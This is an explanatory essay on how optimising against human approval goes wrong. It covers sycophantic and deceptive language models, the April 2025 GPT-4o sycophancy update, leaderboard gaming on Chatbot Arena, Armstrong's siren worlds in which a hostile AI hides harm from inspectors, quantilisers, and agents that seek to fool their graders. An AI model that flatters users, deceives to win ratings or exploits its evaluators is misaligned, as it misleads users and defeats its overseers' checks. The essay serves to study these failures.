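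Simulated audiences lead to similar results outside private conversations. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, optimised language models to win sales, votes and social media engagement. The gains came with more deception:

| What the models competed for | Gain | Accompanying change |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | +6.3% | 14.0% more deceptive marketing |
| Votes | +4.9% | 22.3% more disinformation, 12.5% more populist rhetoric |
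| Engagement | +7.5% | 188.6% more disinformation, 16.3% more promotion of harmful behaviour |

Deception increased even when the models had explicit instructions to be truthful. Buyers and voters can choose a product or candidate without deciding whether the message was true, so their approval is even weaker evidence of honesty than a rating of an answer. But the percentages are relative, so a rise of 188.6% could take disinformation from 1% of posts to 2.9%, or from 10% to 29%. They also don't show that deception produced the gains, since the same training could have made the messages more appealing in honest ways.

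### How people rate advice that takes their side

The best evidence from real people concerns advice about personal conflicts. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that 11 language models endorsed what users had done or planned to do 49% more often, on average, than people did. They also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with them in 51% of cases. In one example described by the news site The Decoder, someone had hung their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. GPT-4o praised their intention to clean up, whereas the top-voted human reply explained that visitors were supposed to take their rubbish home.

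Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being in a conflict like those on the forum and read a response that supported or criticised their behaviour. In the third, they discussed a real conflict from their past with a chatbot for eight turns. The table shows how much the supportive version changed people's answers on seven-point scales, compared with the critical one.

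| Experiment | Feeling in the right | Willingness to make amends | Rated quality of the response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or neutral tone | +2.07 | −1.34 | +0.64 |
| Imagined conflict, adviser described as human or AI | +1.55 | −1.04 | +0.90 |
| Real conflict, live chat | +1.03 | −0.49 | +0.46 |

People who had received support also trusted the adviser more and were about 13% more willing to return to it in the first and third experiments. A developer who trained a model on their ratings, or on how often they came back, would therefore teach it to take users' sides. Cheng and colleagues did not train a model, so they established the incentive but did not test its effect on training.

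Making the response sound less human did not reduce its effect on people's judgement of the conflict. Nor did telling people that it came from an AI, although they then rated it lower and trusted it less. Low trust therefore offers little protection against the effect. An exploratory analysis suggests that the effect arose partly because supportive responses mentioned the other person and their point of view less often.

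The effects were smallest when people discussed their own conflicts. People may hold firmer views about events they lived through, so results from imagined situations could overstate how easily a chatbot sways them. There was also no neutral condition, so we can't tell how much of the difference comes from support and how much from criticism. People may have marked the critical responses down for being unpleasant. Cheng and colleagues had looked for neutral responses, but readers often took them as approval.

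The live experiment raises the problem of Alice and Bob again. In the imagined conflicts, a large group of outsiders had judged the person to be in the wrong, so feeling more in the right was probably a mistake. Nobody had judged the real conflicts. According to an earlier version of the study, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), the researchers deliberately asked about ambiguous situations so that people's views could change. Some participants may therefore have been in the right. The experiment shows that a short conversation can change how people judge themselves, and that they prefer the conversation that makes them feel justified. It doesn't show that every change was for the worse, or that any lasted.

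### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The clearest example from a deployed product is an update to GPT-4o, the model that then powered ChatGPT. OpenAI began releasing it on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. By 27 April OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong. It changed the model's system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on 28 April, which took about a day.

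OpenAI explained the episode twice. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, attributed it to too much focus on short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published three days later, gave more detail. OpenAI trains its models on a weighted combination of rewards for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update combined several changes, including ones involving user feedback, memory and fresher data. One added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

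A small change in weights can reverse which answer a combined reward favours. Suppose the main signal scores an agreeable answer 1 point below an honest one, and user feedback scores it 2 points above. With weights of 80% on the main signal and 20% on user feedback, the agreeable answer scores 0.4 points lower overall (−0.8 + 0.4). With weights of 60% and 40%, it scores 0.2 points higher (−0.6 + 0.8). The main signal penalises agreement in both cases, so a developer who checked each signal separately would see no change.

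Before release, the update did well in automated evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test, which compares two versions on live users, seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody specifically reported sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but none of its release tests measured it. OpenAI released the update despite the testers' unease because users had liked it, and later called this the wrong decision.

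The A/B test was a weak check on this change. OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, users' preferences between responses, and how much they use the product. The update had added a reward that was also based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. If users favour agreeable answers, both the training and the test would reward sycophancy, so a good test result would show only that the training had worked.

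Neither account establishes what made the model more sycophantic. OpenAI calls its explanation an "early assessment" and says only that each change in the update may have played a part. It published no experiment that removed the changes one at a time, and no figures for how much sycophancy rose. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it generally does. The two accounts also leave it unclear how new the feedback signal was. OpenAI first described thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a normal part of how it teaches its models, then said that the update had introduced an additional reward based on them.

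It is also uncertain whether this was evaluator hacking. The A/B results suggest that real users approved of the update, which would be consistent with it. But OpenAI lists user feedback among the signals it was watching when it decided to withdraw the update, so the approval may not have lasted. People can enjoy flattering answers at first and tire of them within days. If that happened here, ratings collected over a longer period might have revealed the problem.

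OpenAI promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, to let volunteers try some updates before release, and to add tests for sycophancy. Longer-term ratings should help with answers that people come to regret. They would help less if the model had changed what people want, and the theorem about planning far ahead suggests that optimising for long-term satisfaction could encourage such changes. OpenAI also said it would block a release over issues such as deception or personality even when A/B results are good, and would count its testers' judgement as a reason to do so, which makes the decision depend less on what users enjoy.

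## Interactive search, where a person picks among candidates each round

A person can also steer optimisation directly, with no reward model and no retraining. In interactive evolutionary computation, a program shows a person several variants of a design, and the person picks the ones they like best. The program alters or combines those to make new variants, and the process repeats until the person is satisfied or gives up.

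Takagi's survey of about 250 papers, *Interactive Evolutionary Computation* (2001), traces the method to the biologist Richard Dawkins, who in 1986 wrote a program that drew branching figures from a few numerical "genes". The genes set the number and angles of the branches. Each time Dawkins picked a figure, the program mutated its genes to draw new ones. Over repeated rounds the figures, which he called biomorphs, came to look like insects. The artist Karl Sims later evolved equations that set the colour of every pixel in an image, and made the animated film *Panspermia* (1991). Users of a similar program, SBART, don't need to understand the equations. They see 20 images at a time, pick their favourites and get 20 new images descended from them.

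Users can also build on one another's choices, as on the website Picbreeder, where people publish images they have evolved and others use them as starting points. *Deep Interactive Evolution* (2018) describes this kind of collaboration as one way to limit fatigue. It proposes another, which is to have users search the outputs of a neural network that generates only one kind of image, such as faces or shoes, so they should find a good one sooner.

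### Letting a model choose the next comparison

Random variation wastes many of the user's choices. Preferential Bayesian optimisation instead fits a statistical model to all the choices so far, and uses it to decide which designs to show next. *Efficient Exploration in Binary and Preferential Bayesian Optimization* (2021) credits the approach to Brochu and colleagues (2010) and González and colleagues (2017), among others. It gives the probability that a person prefers design $x$ to design $x'$ as

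$$P(x \succ x') = \Phi\left(f(x) - f(x')\right)$$

where $f$ is the hidden value of a design to the person and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A difference of 1 means that the person picks the better design 84% of the time, and a difference of 2 raises this to 98%. The model of $f$ is usually a Gaussian process, which assumes that similar designs have similar values and gives an estimate and a margin of uncertainty for designs that nobody has compared.

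One common rule is to show the design with the largest expected improvement over the current favourite. Suppose the model estimates that one design is 0.1 better than the favourite, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and that another is 0.2 worse, with a standard deviation of 1. Possible losses count as zero, so the expected improvements are 0.11 and 0.31, and the program shows the second design. González and colleagues, in *Preferential Bayesian Optimization* (2017), warn that choosing each comparison greedily can still concentrate too much on designs that already look good. They instead model the preference between every possible pair. *Preferential Batch Bayesian Optimization* (2020) extends the method to choices among more than two designs.

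These methods can find what a person likes in fewer rounds. But they learn $f$ only from the person's choices, so they can't detect when the person likes the wrong design.

### When liking is the goal

Someone who evolves a picture for their own pleasure can't be mistaken in liking it, at least at that moment. $R_{\text{human}}$ and $R^*$ are then the same, so there is nothing to hack. Takagi describes other searches of this kind, such as one in which children picked the toy robots that moved most interestingly, and one for the robot-arm path that people found least frightening.

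Hearing aids are different because the wearer has to use the chosen settings for months. An audiologist normally measures a person's hearing and adjusts the device to compensate for hearing loss. In interactive fitting, the wearer listens to speech, background noise or music and rates each setting. Takagi reports that this satisfied wearers more than conventional fitting and made speech easier to understand. The second result is better evidence than the first, since understanding speech is a main purpose of a hearing aid. But neither result shows how well the settings work over months of use, and a portable version was still in field tests.

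Suppose more treble makes speech sound clearer during the fitting, up to a boost of 10 decibels, but the best boost for daily wear is 4 decibels. If each round adds 1 decibel, the first four rounds help the wearer and the next four undo the benefit. After ten rounds the setting is worse than the original, even though the wearer preferred the result of every round to the one before. A wearer who got tired and stopped early would have ended up with a better setting.

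Several other applications in Takagi's survey carry a similar risk. Doctors have judged filters for medical scans by eye, but a filter that makes a scan look clearer could still hide signs of disease. Marketing experts have picked the most sensible-looking rules from customer surveys, but these may be false. A witness can evolve a picture of a suspect by choosing among composite faces. If the witness's memory shifts towards the faces on the screen, they may become more satisfied with the picture as it becomes less accurate.

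In one study that Takagi cites, users evolved filters to repair distorted speech, and other listeners also judged the result significantly better than the distorted original. This makes it unlikely that the users had merely got used to their own filters, but it can't rule out a bias that all the listeners shared.

### How much selection a person can supply

One way to measure the strength of such a search is to count the bits of information in the person's choices. One bit halves the number of possibilities, so picking one of nine candidates supplies at most $\log_2 9$, or about 3.17 bits. The table compares several searches, assuming the person picks one candidate per round.

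| Search | Rounds | Maximum selection |
|---|---|---|
| Best of 1,000 | 1 | 10 bits |
| Toy robots, 9 at a time | 5–7 | 16–22 bits |
| SBART, 20 images at a time | 10–20 | 43–86 bits |
| 9 candidates at a time | 30 | 95 bits |

The totals grow quickly because each round starts from the previous winner. Thirty rounds with nine candidates allow about $4 \times 10^{28}$ different sequences of choices, far more than anyone could generate and rank in a single round. These figures are upper limits on how precisely a person could direct the search. They don't measure how much the design improves, because even perfect choices achieve little if the program never produces good variants.

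Thirty rounds is also more than most people will do. Takagi puts the usual maximum at 10 or 20, and *Multi-agent evolutionary systems for the generation of complex virtual worlds* (2016) notes that tired users choose more slowly and lose concentration. If a user picks the best of nine candidates half the time and otherwise picks one of the rest at random, each choice supplies only 0.67 bits of information about which candidate was best. If the user starts guessing after 15 rounds, the total is about 10 bits, the same as one perfect choice from 1,000 candidates.

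Changing aims have a similar effect. A user who wants a calm picture for 15 rounds and a dramatic one for the next 15 has made only half of their choices with the final aim in mind. This does no harm if they are exploring for pleasure, but it matters more for the witness, whose target shouldn't change.

Takagi cites simulations in which fluctuations measured in people's ratings had little effect on the search. One likely reason is that people can't distinguish many similar designs, so the search only has to reach a region of good ones. Consistent errors are a bigger problem because they steer the search towards the designs they favour, while random fluctuations mostly make selection less efficient. In the treble example, a wearer who rated with perfect consistency would reach the bad setting fastest.

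How much these tools help may also depend on the user's experience. In a study of lighting for computer-generated scenes, interactive evolution helped people with little or no design experience, but not experienced designers, who already knew what they wanted and how to get it.

### Surrogates that spare the user

Researchers have tried several ways to reduce the user's effort. *Paired Comparisons-based Interactive Differential Evolution* (2009) has people compare two candidates at a time, though tests with real users were only planned. *Eye-Tracking Evolutionary Algorithm to minimize user's fatigue in IEC* (2008) proposes tracking the user's gaze. But people also look at things because they are strange or ugly, so the search could favour eye-catching designs over ones the user likes.

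A more powerful remedy is a surrogate model, which predicts the user's choices and makes some of them on the user's behalf. *Controllable Exploration of a Design Space via Interactive Quality Diversity* (2023) describes earlier work that updated such a model after every choice and used it to select designs in the generations between choices. Takagi describes a robot that learned to avoid obstacles. A person judged its behaviour in the first phase of learning, and a model of that person's judgements replaced the person in the second.

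The surrogate is a learned reward, so it brings back reward-model over-optimisation. If the surrogate controls nine generations for every one the user judges, it makes 90% of the selections. The designs can then drift towards whatever the surrogate overrates. The user may notice at the next choice, but if all the candidates have the same fault by then, picking the best of them won't remove it. *Controllable Exploration of a Design Space via Interactive Quality Diversity* also notes that users lose immediate control, and that the surrogate can follow their latest choices too closely or not closely enough.

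Preferential Bayesian optimisation also relies on a learned model, but in its basic form the person judges every comparison. A design that the model overrates will usually lose when the person sees it, and the model can then lower its estimate. This protects against errors in the model but not against errors in the person's judgement.

### Public votes as a slow search

Chatbot Arena, later called LMArena and now Arena, supports a slower search of the same kind. Visitors to the site enter a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the one they prefer. The site turns the votes into ratings using the Bradley-Terry formula. Developers supply new candidates by submitting models, and can keep working on the ones that voters like. Many people use the leaderboard to find the most capable models, so they treat the votes as evidence of capability and not only of which answers visitors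 enjoyed reading.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied data on two million votes and 243 models. They found that some developers had privately tested several unreleased variants and could publish only the best result. Meta had 27 variants on the main leaderboard in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, and Google had 10 in the first three months of 2025. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard.

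Picking the best of 27 variants gives at most 4.8 bits of information, less than two rounds of choosing among nine candidates. But developers can repeat the process with each release and train on the votes in between. A variant can also score high because it happened to be judged by generous voters, or because voters really do prefer it.

To show the effect of luck, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a small Cohere model. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models ranked between them. LMArena correctly objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that this difference was within the margin of error. The margins were about 21 points, and if they are 95% intervals, identical copies should differ by about 12 points on average. But with margins of that size, choosing the highest score would exploit this noise, adding about 6 points on average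 with two identical copies and about 22 points with 27 copies.

The two sides disagree about how large the effect is in practice. In a simulation by Singh and colleagues, testing 20 variants raised the best score by about 50 points, although a summary in the same paper gives about 100 points for 10 variants. LMArena replied that these figures depend on how much the simulated variants differ, and that the researchers had chosen this amount arbitrarily. LMArena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, falling to zero as new votes came in.

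Collecting new votes removes the effect of luck on a model's score, but not the effect of voters' taste. When Singh and colleagues submitted two different versions of a larger model, they scored 1097 and 1059, a gap that is harder to attribute to chance alone. Only taste can lead to evaluator hacking, because a lucky score doesn't mean that anyone likes the model more. According to The Decoder, LMArena defended private testing by saying it is good to help models optimise for millions of people's preferences. This is true if those preferences are the goal, but it doesn't address the worry that voters can prefer a worse answer.

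As of April 2026, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* still allows developers to test several unreleased variants. If a model was tested before release, its score now counts as preliminary until enough people have voted on the public version. This addresses scores inflated by luck, but developers can still release whichever variant voters find most pleasing.

### Training on the votes

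Developers can also train on data from the leaderboard. Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a 7-billion-parameter model on different mixtures of data and tested them on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the site. The copy trained without leaderboard data won 23.5% of its comparisons with Llama 3.1 8B. The win rate rose to 42.7% when the mixture contained 30% leaderboard data and to 49.9% when it contained 70%. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell slightly, from 66.5% without leaderboard data to 64.4% with the 30% mixture and 65.9% with the 70% mixture.

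Part of the gain may come from familiarity with the prompts. Singh and colleagues found that 7.3% of prompts from December 2024 reappeared word for word the following month. As LMArena pointed out, a language model judged the answers, so the gain doesn't establish that training made them more pleasing to people. The MMLU scores also don't show that the gain was superficial, because a model can become better at following instructions without knowing more facts.

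### Llama 4's experimental entry

The best-known dispute about optimising for voters concerns Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, released in April 2025. In its announcement, quoted in Willison's collection of blog posts *llama 4* (2025), Meta gave a leaderboard score of 1417 for an "experimental chat version", which was not the model that people could download. LMArena said in a statement, also quoted by Willison, that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the entry "to optimize for human preference".

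LMArena then published more than 2,000 of the votes, along with the prompts and answers. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that the experimental version gave longer answers with more formatting and frequent emoticons. According to AI News, the public version ranked below several older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, when LMArena tested it. Meta said it experiments with many variants, and heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that no rule specifically prohibited customised entries.

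The difference in rank suggests that Meta's customisation won votes, but it is weaker evidence of evaluator hacking. Nobody reported whether the experimental version's answers were less accurate or less useful than the public version's. If they were just as accurate and useful but more enjoyable to read, whether this counts as hacking depends on what the leaderboard is supposed to measure. Arena's current rules require developers who want an unreleased model on the leaderboard to confirm in writing that the public version will be identical. This would prevent the mismatch, but a developer could still customise a model to win votes and then release that same version.

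### Adjusting the votes for style

The platform's main response to the influence of style is statistical. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added length and formatting to the Bradley-Terry formula. With length alone, the probability that model A beats model B is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B + \gamma z)}}, \qquad z = \frac{\ell_A - \ell_B}{\ell_A + \ell_B}$$

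where $\ell_A$ and $\ell_B$ are the lengths of the two answers and $\gamma$ is the effect of length on votes. If $\gamma$ were 1 and the answers had 600 and 200 tokens, $z$ would be 0.5, and the longer answer would win 62% of the time even if the two models were equally good. Fitting $\gamma$ together with the models' scores removes this advantage from the ratings.

After the adjustment, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose. Length had by far the largest effect. In April 2025, *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, by Chen, Chiang and colleagues, added emoji and tone to the adjustment, which lowered Llama 4's experimental entry and Grok-3 and raised Claude 3.7. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, but the number of emoji had almost no effect after adjusting for length, formatting and tone. Llama 4's emoji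 may therefore have mattered less than its longer answers.

Both analyses are observational, as their authors acknowledge. A longer answer may win because it explains more, in which case the adjustment takes away credit that the model deserved. The adjustment also covers only the features that someone thought to include. If developers chose variants by their adjusted scores, they would have less reason to add length but more reason to use any persuasive habit that the formula omits. Arena publishes style-adjusted ratings for only four of its ten leaderboards, and none of those four ranks image or video generators.

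Asking voters to rate accuracy separately may not solve the problem. *Style Over Substance* (2025) found that answers with factual errors got better ratings than answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. Scoring qualities such as accuracy separately made language-model judges more reliable, but did not significantly improve crowdworkers' ratings.

Style is only part of what people want from a chatbot. In a draft study of demand for language models, the economist Caoui estimates that improvements in model intelligence account for 61% of the average user's benefit from better models, and 71% for coding. But demand estimates are based on people's choices, so they can count it as a benefit when someone mistakenly chooses a convincing wrong answer.

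## Choosing plans by how good they look

People can also judge plans, not just finished answers or pictures. They look at a forecast of each plan's outcome and approve the one they like best. Armstrong (2014) argues in *Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search* that choosing plans this way becomes dangerous if the search for them is thorough enough.

Armstrong starts with a thought experiment about a superintelligent AI that is secretly hostile. People have restricted it to designing future worlds, which it shows to human inspectors along with instructions for bringing each one about. If the inspectors approve a world, the instructions will produce exactly that world. The AI can still do harm by designing a world that is irresistible to the inspectors but hides terrible suffering where they would never find it. Armstrong calls this a siren world.

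The argument also works without the hostile AI:

- Inspectors can check only a small part of any future. Their criteria include their values, the questions they would ask and the tests they would run, but a whole world is far more complicated than all of these together.
- Some terrible worlds score higher on these criteria than any good world.
- A search through all possible worlds for the highest score will therefore pick a terrible one.

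A search can find a siren world even if nobody intends to deceive. Any siren world that a hostile AI could design is already one of the possibilities, so a complete search will come across it.

Armstrong also describes marketing worlds, in which everything serves to impress the inspectors. Any badness in a marketing world is a side effect of looking good, whereas a siren world is bad by design and hides it. He compares a world of happy, independent people with a world of human-like puppets. The puppets would score higher because they can display whatever signs of happiness the inspectors look for, while the happy people don't keep announcing their happiness in case someone is watching. Adding more checks doesn't remove the problem. If developers filter worlds with a summary score, then run automated tests, then have a person look at the winner, the search will favour worlds that pass all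 three checks.

The claim that terrible worlds score highest needs the most support. Armstrong accepts that good worlds may be far more common than siren worlds, because a siren world must contain both suffering and some way to conceal it. But a search for the top score can still pick a siren world, even if such worlds are very rare.

### Do the unchecked features have to suffer?

A commenter on Armstrong's post objected that the things people value tend to go together. For example, a world with few abortions would probably also have less poverty and fewer unwanted pregnancies. Armstrong replied that the world with the fewest abortions might have no conceptions, or no people. Similarly, many worlds have plenty of both apples and bananas, but the world with the most bananas probably has no apples.

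The reader answered that a car designed for speed and efficiency will be aerodynamic even if nobody asks for that. This unchecked feature is safe because a car needs it to do well on the features people check. Other features compete with the checked ones for resources, and in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, optimisation can then reduce them to their minimum. A feature can also be at risk because removing it makes a good appearance easier to produce. Armstrong gives the example of liberty, since a system with more control over people can better make them look free and happy.

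Another reader pointed out that the highest-scoring world could be worse than the best world and still be better than most. If score and true value were unrelated among worlds that pass some minimum standard, the top scorer would on average be as good as a random world from that group. Armstrong replied that reaching the top score probably takes effort away from whatever the score omits. The earlier calculations showed that strong selection can raise or lower quality depending on the evaluator's errors, so knowing that score and value differ isn't enough to settle the disagreement.

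A third reader suggested that the search might turn to appearances because a world gets harder to improve as it gets better, while exploiting a human bias stays about as easy as before. Suppose a planner has 225 units of effort. Spending $g$ units on real improvements adds $10\sqrt{g}$ points to both the true value and the score, while each unit spent on impressing the inspectors adds 1 point to the score only. After the first 25 units of improvement, another unit raises the score more if it is spent on impressing the inspectors. The highest-scoring plan therefore spends 25 units on improvements and 200 on impressing the inspectors, for a score of 250 and a true value of 50. Spending all 225 units on improvements would give a true value of 150.

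This is wasteful but not terrible, since the world is still better than it was with no effort. If each unit spent on impressing also did half a point of unseen damage, the true value would be −50. Diminishing returns can therefore explain why a search neglects real quality, but the outcome is terrible only if the efforts to impress also do harm.

damiensnyder, in *damiensnyder's shortform*, passes on a suggestion for testing this by analogy: find the image that an image classifier rates as most like a cat, and see whether people think it looks like one. Unconstrained searches of this kind often produce patterns that people wouldn't recognise as anything. But a careful inspector may be much harder to fool than a classifier, so this is only weak support for siren worlds.

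Another commenter on Armstrong's post proposed a more direct test, in which researchers give the search only half of the criteria people care about and measure how often the result meets the other half. They could try this with existing systems on ordinary design problems. However, they could hide only criteria they can name and measure, and results may meet the criteria nobody has thought of less often.

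### Does a smaller search improve the odds?

Armstrong recommends searching less. In a reply to a sceptical reader, he supposes that 1 world in $10^{100}$ is acceptable and 1 in $10^{120}$ is a siren or marketing world. The inspectors could then draw $10^{101}$ or $10^{102}$ worlds at random and choose the one with the highest score. The table shows what samples of different sizes would contain.

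| Worlds drawn | Acceptable worlds expected | Siren or marketing worlds expected | Chance that one of these wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{99}$ | 0.1 | $10^{-21}$ | 1 in $10^{21}$ |
| $10^{102}$ | 100 | $10^{-18}$ | 1 in $10^{18}$ |
| $10^{110}$ | $10^{10}$ | $10^{-10}$ | 1 in $10^{10}$ |
| $10^{121}$ | $10^{21}$ | 10 | Over 99.99% |

The smallest sample will probably contain nothing acceptable, and the largest will almost certainly lead to disaster. A sample of $10^{110}$ worlds should contain about ten billion acceptable ones and almost surely no siren worlds.

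The sceptical reader objected, correctly, that a smaller sample still contains, on average, one siren for every $10^{20}$ acceptable worlds. But the risk of picking a siren also depends on how the inspectors choose. If they take the first world that meets their standard, they will pick a siren once in $10^{20}$ searches, however many worlds are available. If they take the highest scorer, a single siren will beat all the acceptable worlds, so every extra draw adds to the risk. Armstrong agreed that taking the first acceptable world was better than his own proposal. The drawback is that the chosen world may be only just acceptable.

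The calculation also assumes that no worlds score between the acceptable ones and the sirens. Suppose 1 world in $10^{105}$ is bad and scores a little higher than the acceptable ones. A sample of $10^{110}$ would contain about 100,000 of these bad worlds, and one of them would score highest. A sample of $10^{102}$ would have only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing one. Stopping soon after acceptable worlds begin to appear is therefore safer, and the inspectors would do so under Armstrong's figures.

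Misleading worlds may not be rare. One commenter on Armstrong's post noted that a future run by an AI with slightly wrong goals could look very good, and that slightly wrong goals are probably easier to produce than exactly right ones. If misleading worlds outnumbered acceptable ones, even taking the first world that passed would usually mean choosing one of them.

The hardest assumption to satisfy is that the inspectors draw worlds at random. The observable universe contains about $10^{80}$ atoms, so no computer could examine $10^{100}$ worlds one by one. A practical search has to build promising plans step by step, and if the inspectors' scores guide each step, the rarity of sirens offers much less protection. Finding 1 world in $10^{100}$ takes about 332 bits of selection, and finding 1 in $10^{120}$ takes about 399. Someone choosing perfectly among nine candidates per round could reach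 332 bits in 105 rounds and 399 bits in 126.

Armstrong also suggests limiting the search to a list of realistic options. Twenty-five yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to support a particular charity, give about 33 million possible futures. That is too few to contain a marketing world by chance, and since people chose the decisions for their importance, some of the futures are likely to be acceptable. The protection fails if one of the options creates a system that tries to impress the inspectors. A commenter imagined that buying shares in a small AI company could lead to a powerful system years later, which would have reason to make its own future look good to the inspectors. It could fill that future with persuasive arguments for building such a system and instructions for doing so. An inspector who followed them would create the system even if people decided not to buy the shares.

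Paul Christiano, whose work partly inspired Armstrong's argument, asked why anyone would make the search more powerful than the evaluation. His own proposal defined "good" as whatever an idealised process of human reflection would conclude was good, and did not involve a brute-force search for good worlds. Armstrong replied that a powerful search requires only a powerful AI, whereas an excellent evaluation requires people to have largely worked out how to specify what they value. His argument therefore applies best where developers can improve the search faster than they can improve the evaluation.

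### Quantilisers

A quantiliser limits the search in a way that allows a mathematical guarantee. Jessica Taylor developed the idea for systems whose objective omits something important, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute announced it in a 2015 notice, *New paper*. Her example is a system that has to make money on the stock market but doesn't take into account whether it causes a crash.

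A quantiliser starts with a trusted distribution of actions, such as the actions human traders normally take. It ranks the actions by score and picks at random from the top fraction $q$, keeping their relative frequencies. With $q = 0.1$, it picks from the best-scoring 10%. With $q = 1$, it imitates the traders, and as $q$ approaches zero, it becomes a maximiser.

Let $D(a)$ be the probability of action $a$ under the trusted distribution and $Q(a)$ its probability under the quantiliser. Actions below the top fraction get a probability of zero. Those inside it have a total probability of $q$ under $D$, so dividing each by $q$ makes them add up to one. An action on the boundary may get less than its full share. This gives the property that Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, proves as a lemma:

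$$Q(a) \leq \frac{D(a)}{q}$$

Now let $h(a)$ be the harm that action $a$ does, which is never negative. Multiplying both sides by $h(a)$ and adding up over all the actions gives

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[h] = \sum_a Q(a)\,h(a) \;\leq\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_a D(a)\,h(a) = \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_D[h]$$

Expected harm is therefore at most $1/q$ times its level under the trusted distribution. If the traders do 0.001 units of harm on average, a quantiliser with $q = 0.01$ does at most 0.1 on average. This bound holds even if the developers don't know which actions are harmful.

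The worst case can occur because all the harm may lie in the top fraction. If 1 action in 1,000 is disastrous and evaluators rate it highest, a quantiliser with $q = 0.01$ chooses it 10% of the time, and one with $q = 0.001$ always chooses it. Best-of-n with $1/q$ draws has the same upper limit on this probability.

The guarantee can also fail if developers subtract hidden benefits when they measure harm. Suppose 1% of the traders' actions do 100 units of hidden harm each, and the rest do 1 unit of hidden good each. The hidden effects average almost zero, so the traders look harmless. But if the harmful actions score highest, a quantiliser with $q = 0.01$ does 100 units of harm every time. The bound itself is correct, because the traders' average harm is 1 unit before subtracting the benefits. Developers who looked only at overall results would have estimated that average at almost zero.

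Carey works out what developers can guarantee when they know only this overall average. If hidden benefits have an upper limit, a quantiliser's guarantee is as good as any other strategy's, though it weakens as the limit rises. If hidden effects could be arbitrarily good or bad, only imitating the demonstrations has any guarantee. If only hidden harms have a limit, either imitation or full maximisation gives the best guarantee.

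Repeated use also weakens the bound. If a system makes ten choices in a row with $q = 0.1$, it can make a harmful sequence of actions up to $10^{10}$ times as probable as it was among people. Treating the whole sequence as one choice avoids this, but developers then need a trusted distribution over entire plans.

Critics have also questioned how useful a quantiliser can be. One with $q = 1/1{,}000$ supplies about ten bits of selection, so it can find a plan that a person would come up with once in 1,000 tries. Finding a plan that people would come up with only once in a billion tries requires a much smaller $q$, which raises the limit on harm to a billion times the baseline. A system with a modest goal can also come into conflict with people who might prevent it from reaching that goal.

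Carey tested the idea in three simulated tasks, using proxy scores that the maximisers learned to exploit. A car that earned points for being further to the right stayed on the right-hand hill instead of going to the finish line. A hopping robot that earned points for leaning forward fell over. A pinball player trapped the ball between two bumpers, where it could bounce and score indefinitely. The quantilisers imitated only the human demonstrations with the highest proxy scores and achieved more of the true goal than the maximisers in all three tasks.

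The quantilisers did less well against a system that imitated all the demonstrations. One quantiliser, using the top 1%, clearly beat this system with the robot, but the quantilisers did somewhat worse than it with the car and at pinball. Carey's summary, that quantilisation outperforms the baselines on these tasks, is therefore too strong. The theoretical guarantee applied only to pinball, so it doesn't explain the success with the robot. In practice, a quantiliser has to learn its distribution from a limited number of demonstrations, which adds errors that the theory leaves out.

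### Agents that try to get high grades

In 2022 the AI safety researcher Alex Turner made a related argument about what an AI agent is trying to achieve. Many proposals for safe AI combine an actor, which suggests plans, with a grader, which scores them. Developers train the actor to look for the plans that the grader will score highest.

Suppose the grader estimates how many diamonds a plan will produce. One plan produces 10 diamonds and gets a score of 10. Another produces none, but a flaw in the grader gives it a score of 1,000. An agent that knows about the flaw will still prefer the second plan if it wants high scores, but will prefer the first if it cares about diamonds.

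Turner illustrates the difference with two children whose mothers want them to work hard at school. One child cares about doing whatever his mother would judge to be hard work, so he benefits from finding ways to fool her. The other cares about working hard. When his friends start talking about a video game, he predicts that the conversation will distract him in class, so he leaves. He may compare and rate several plans, but he isn't trying to find the plan with the highest rating.

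The argument doesn't cover every use of a grader, since rewarding an agent during training changes its behaviour but doesn't necessarily make reward its goal. The problem also doesn't depend on tampering, because the grader could be purely hypothetical, such as the judgement Albert Einstein would reach after thinking about the plan. Turner is about 95% confident that developers won't train a grader that can withstand an actor of similar intelligence, and about 90% confident that this will hold even if the grader is reasonably smarter than the actor. These are personal estimates, not based on experiments. He makes exceptions for graders that approve only a few plans written in advance, and for agents with very few possible actions.

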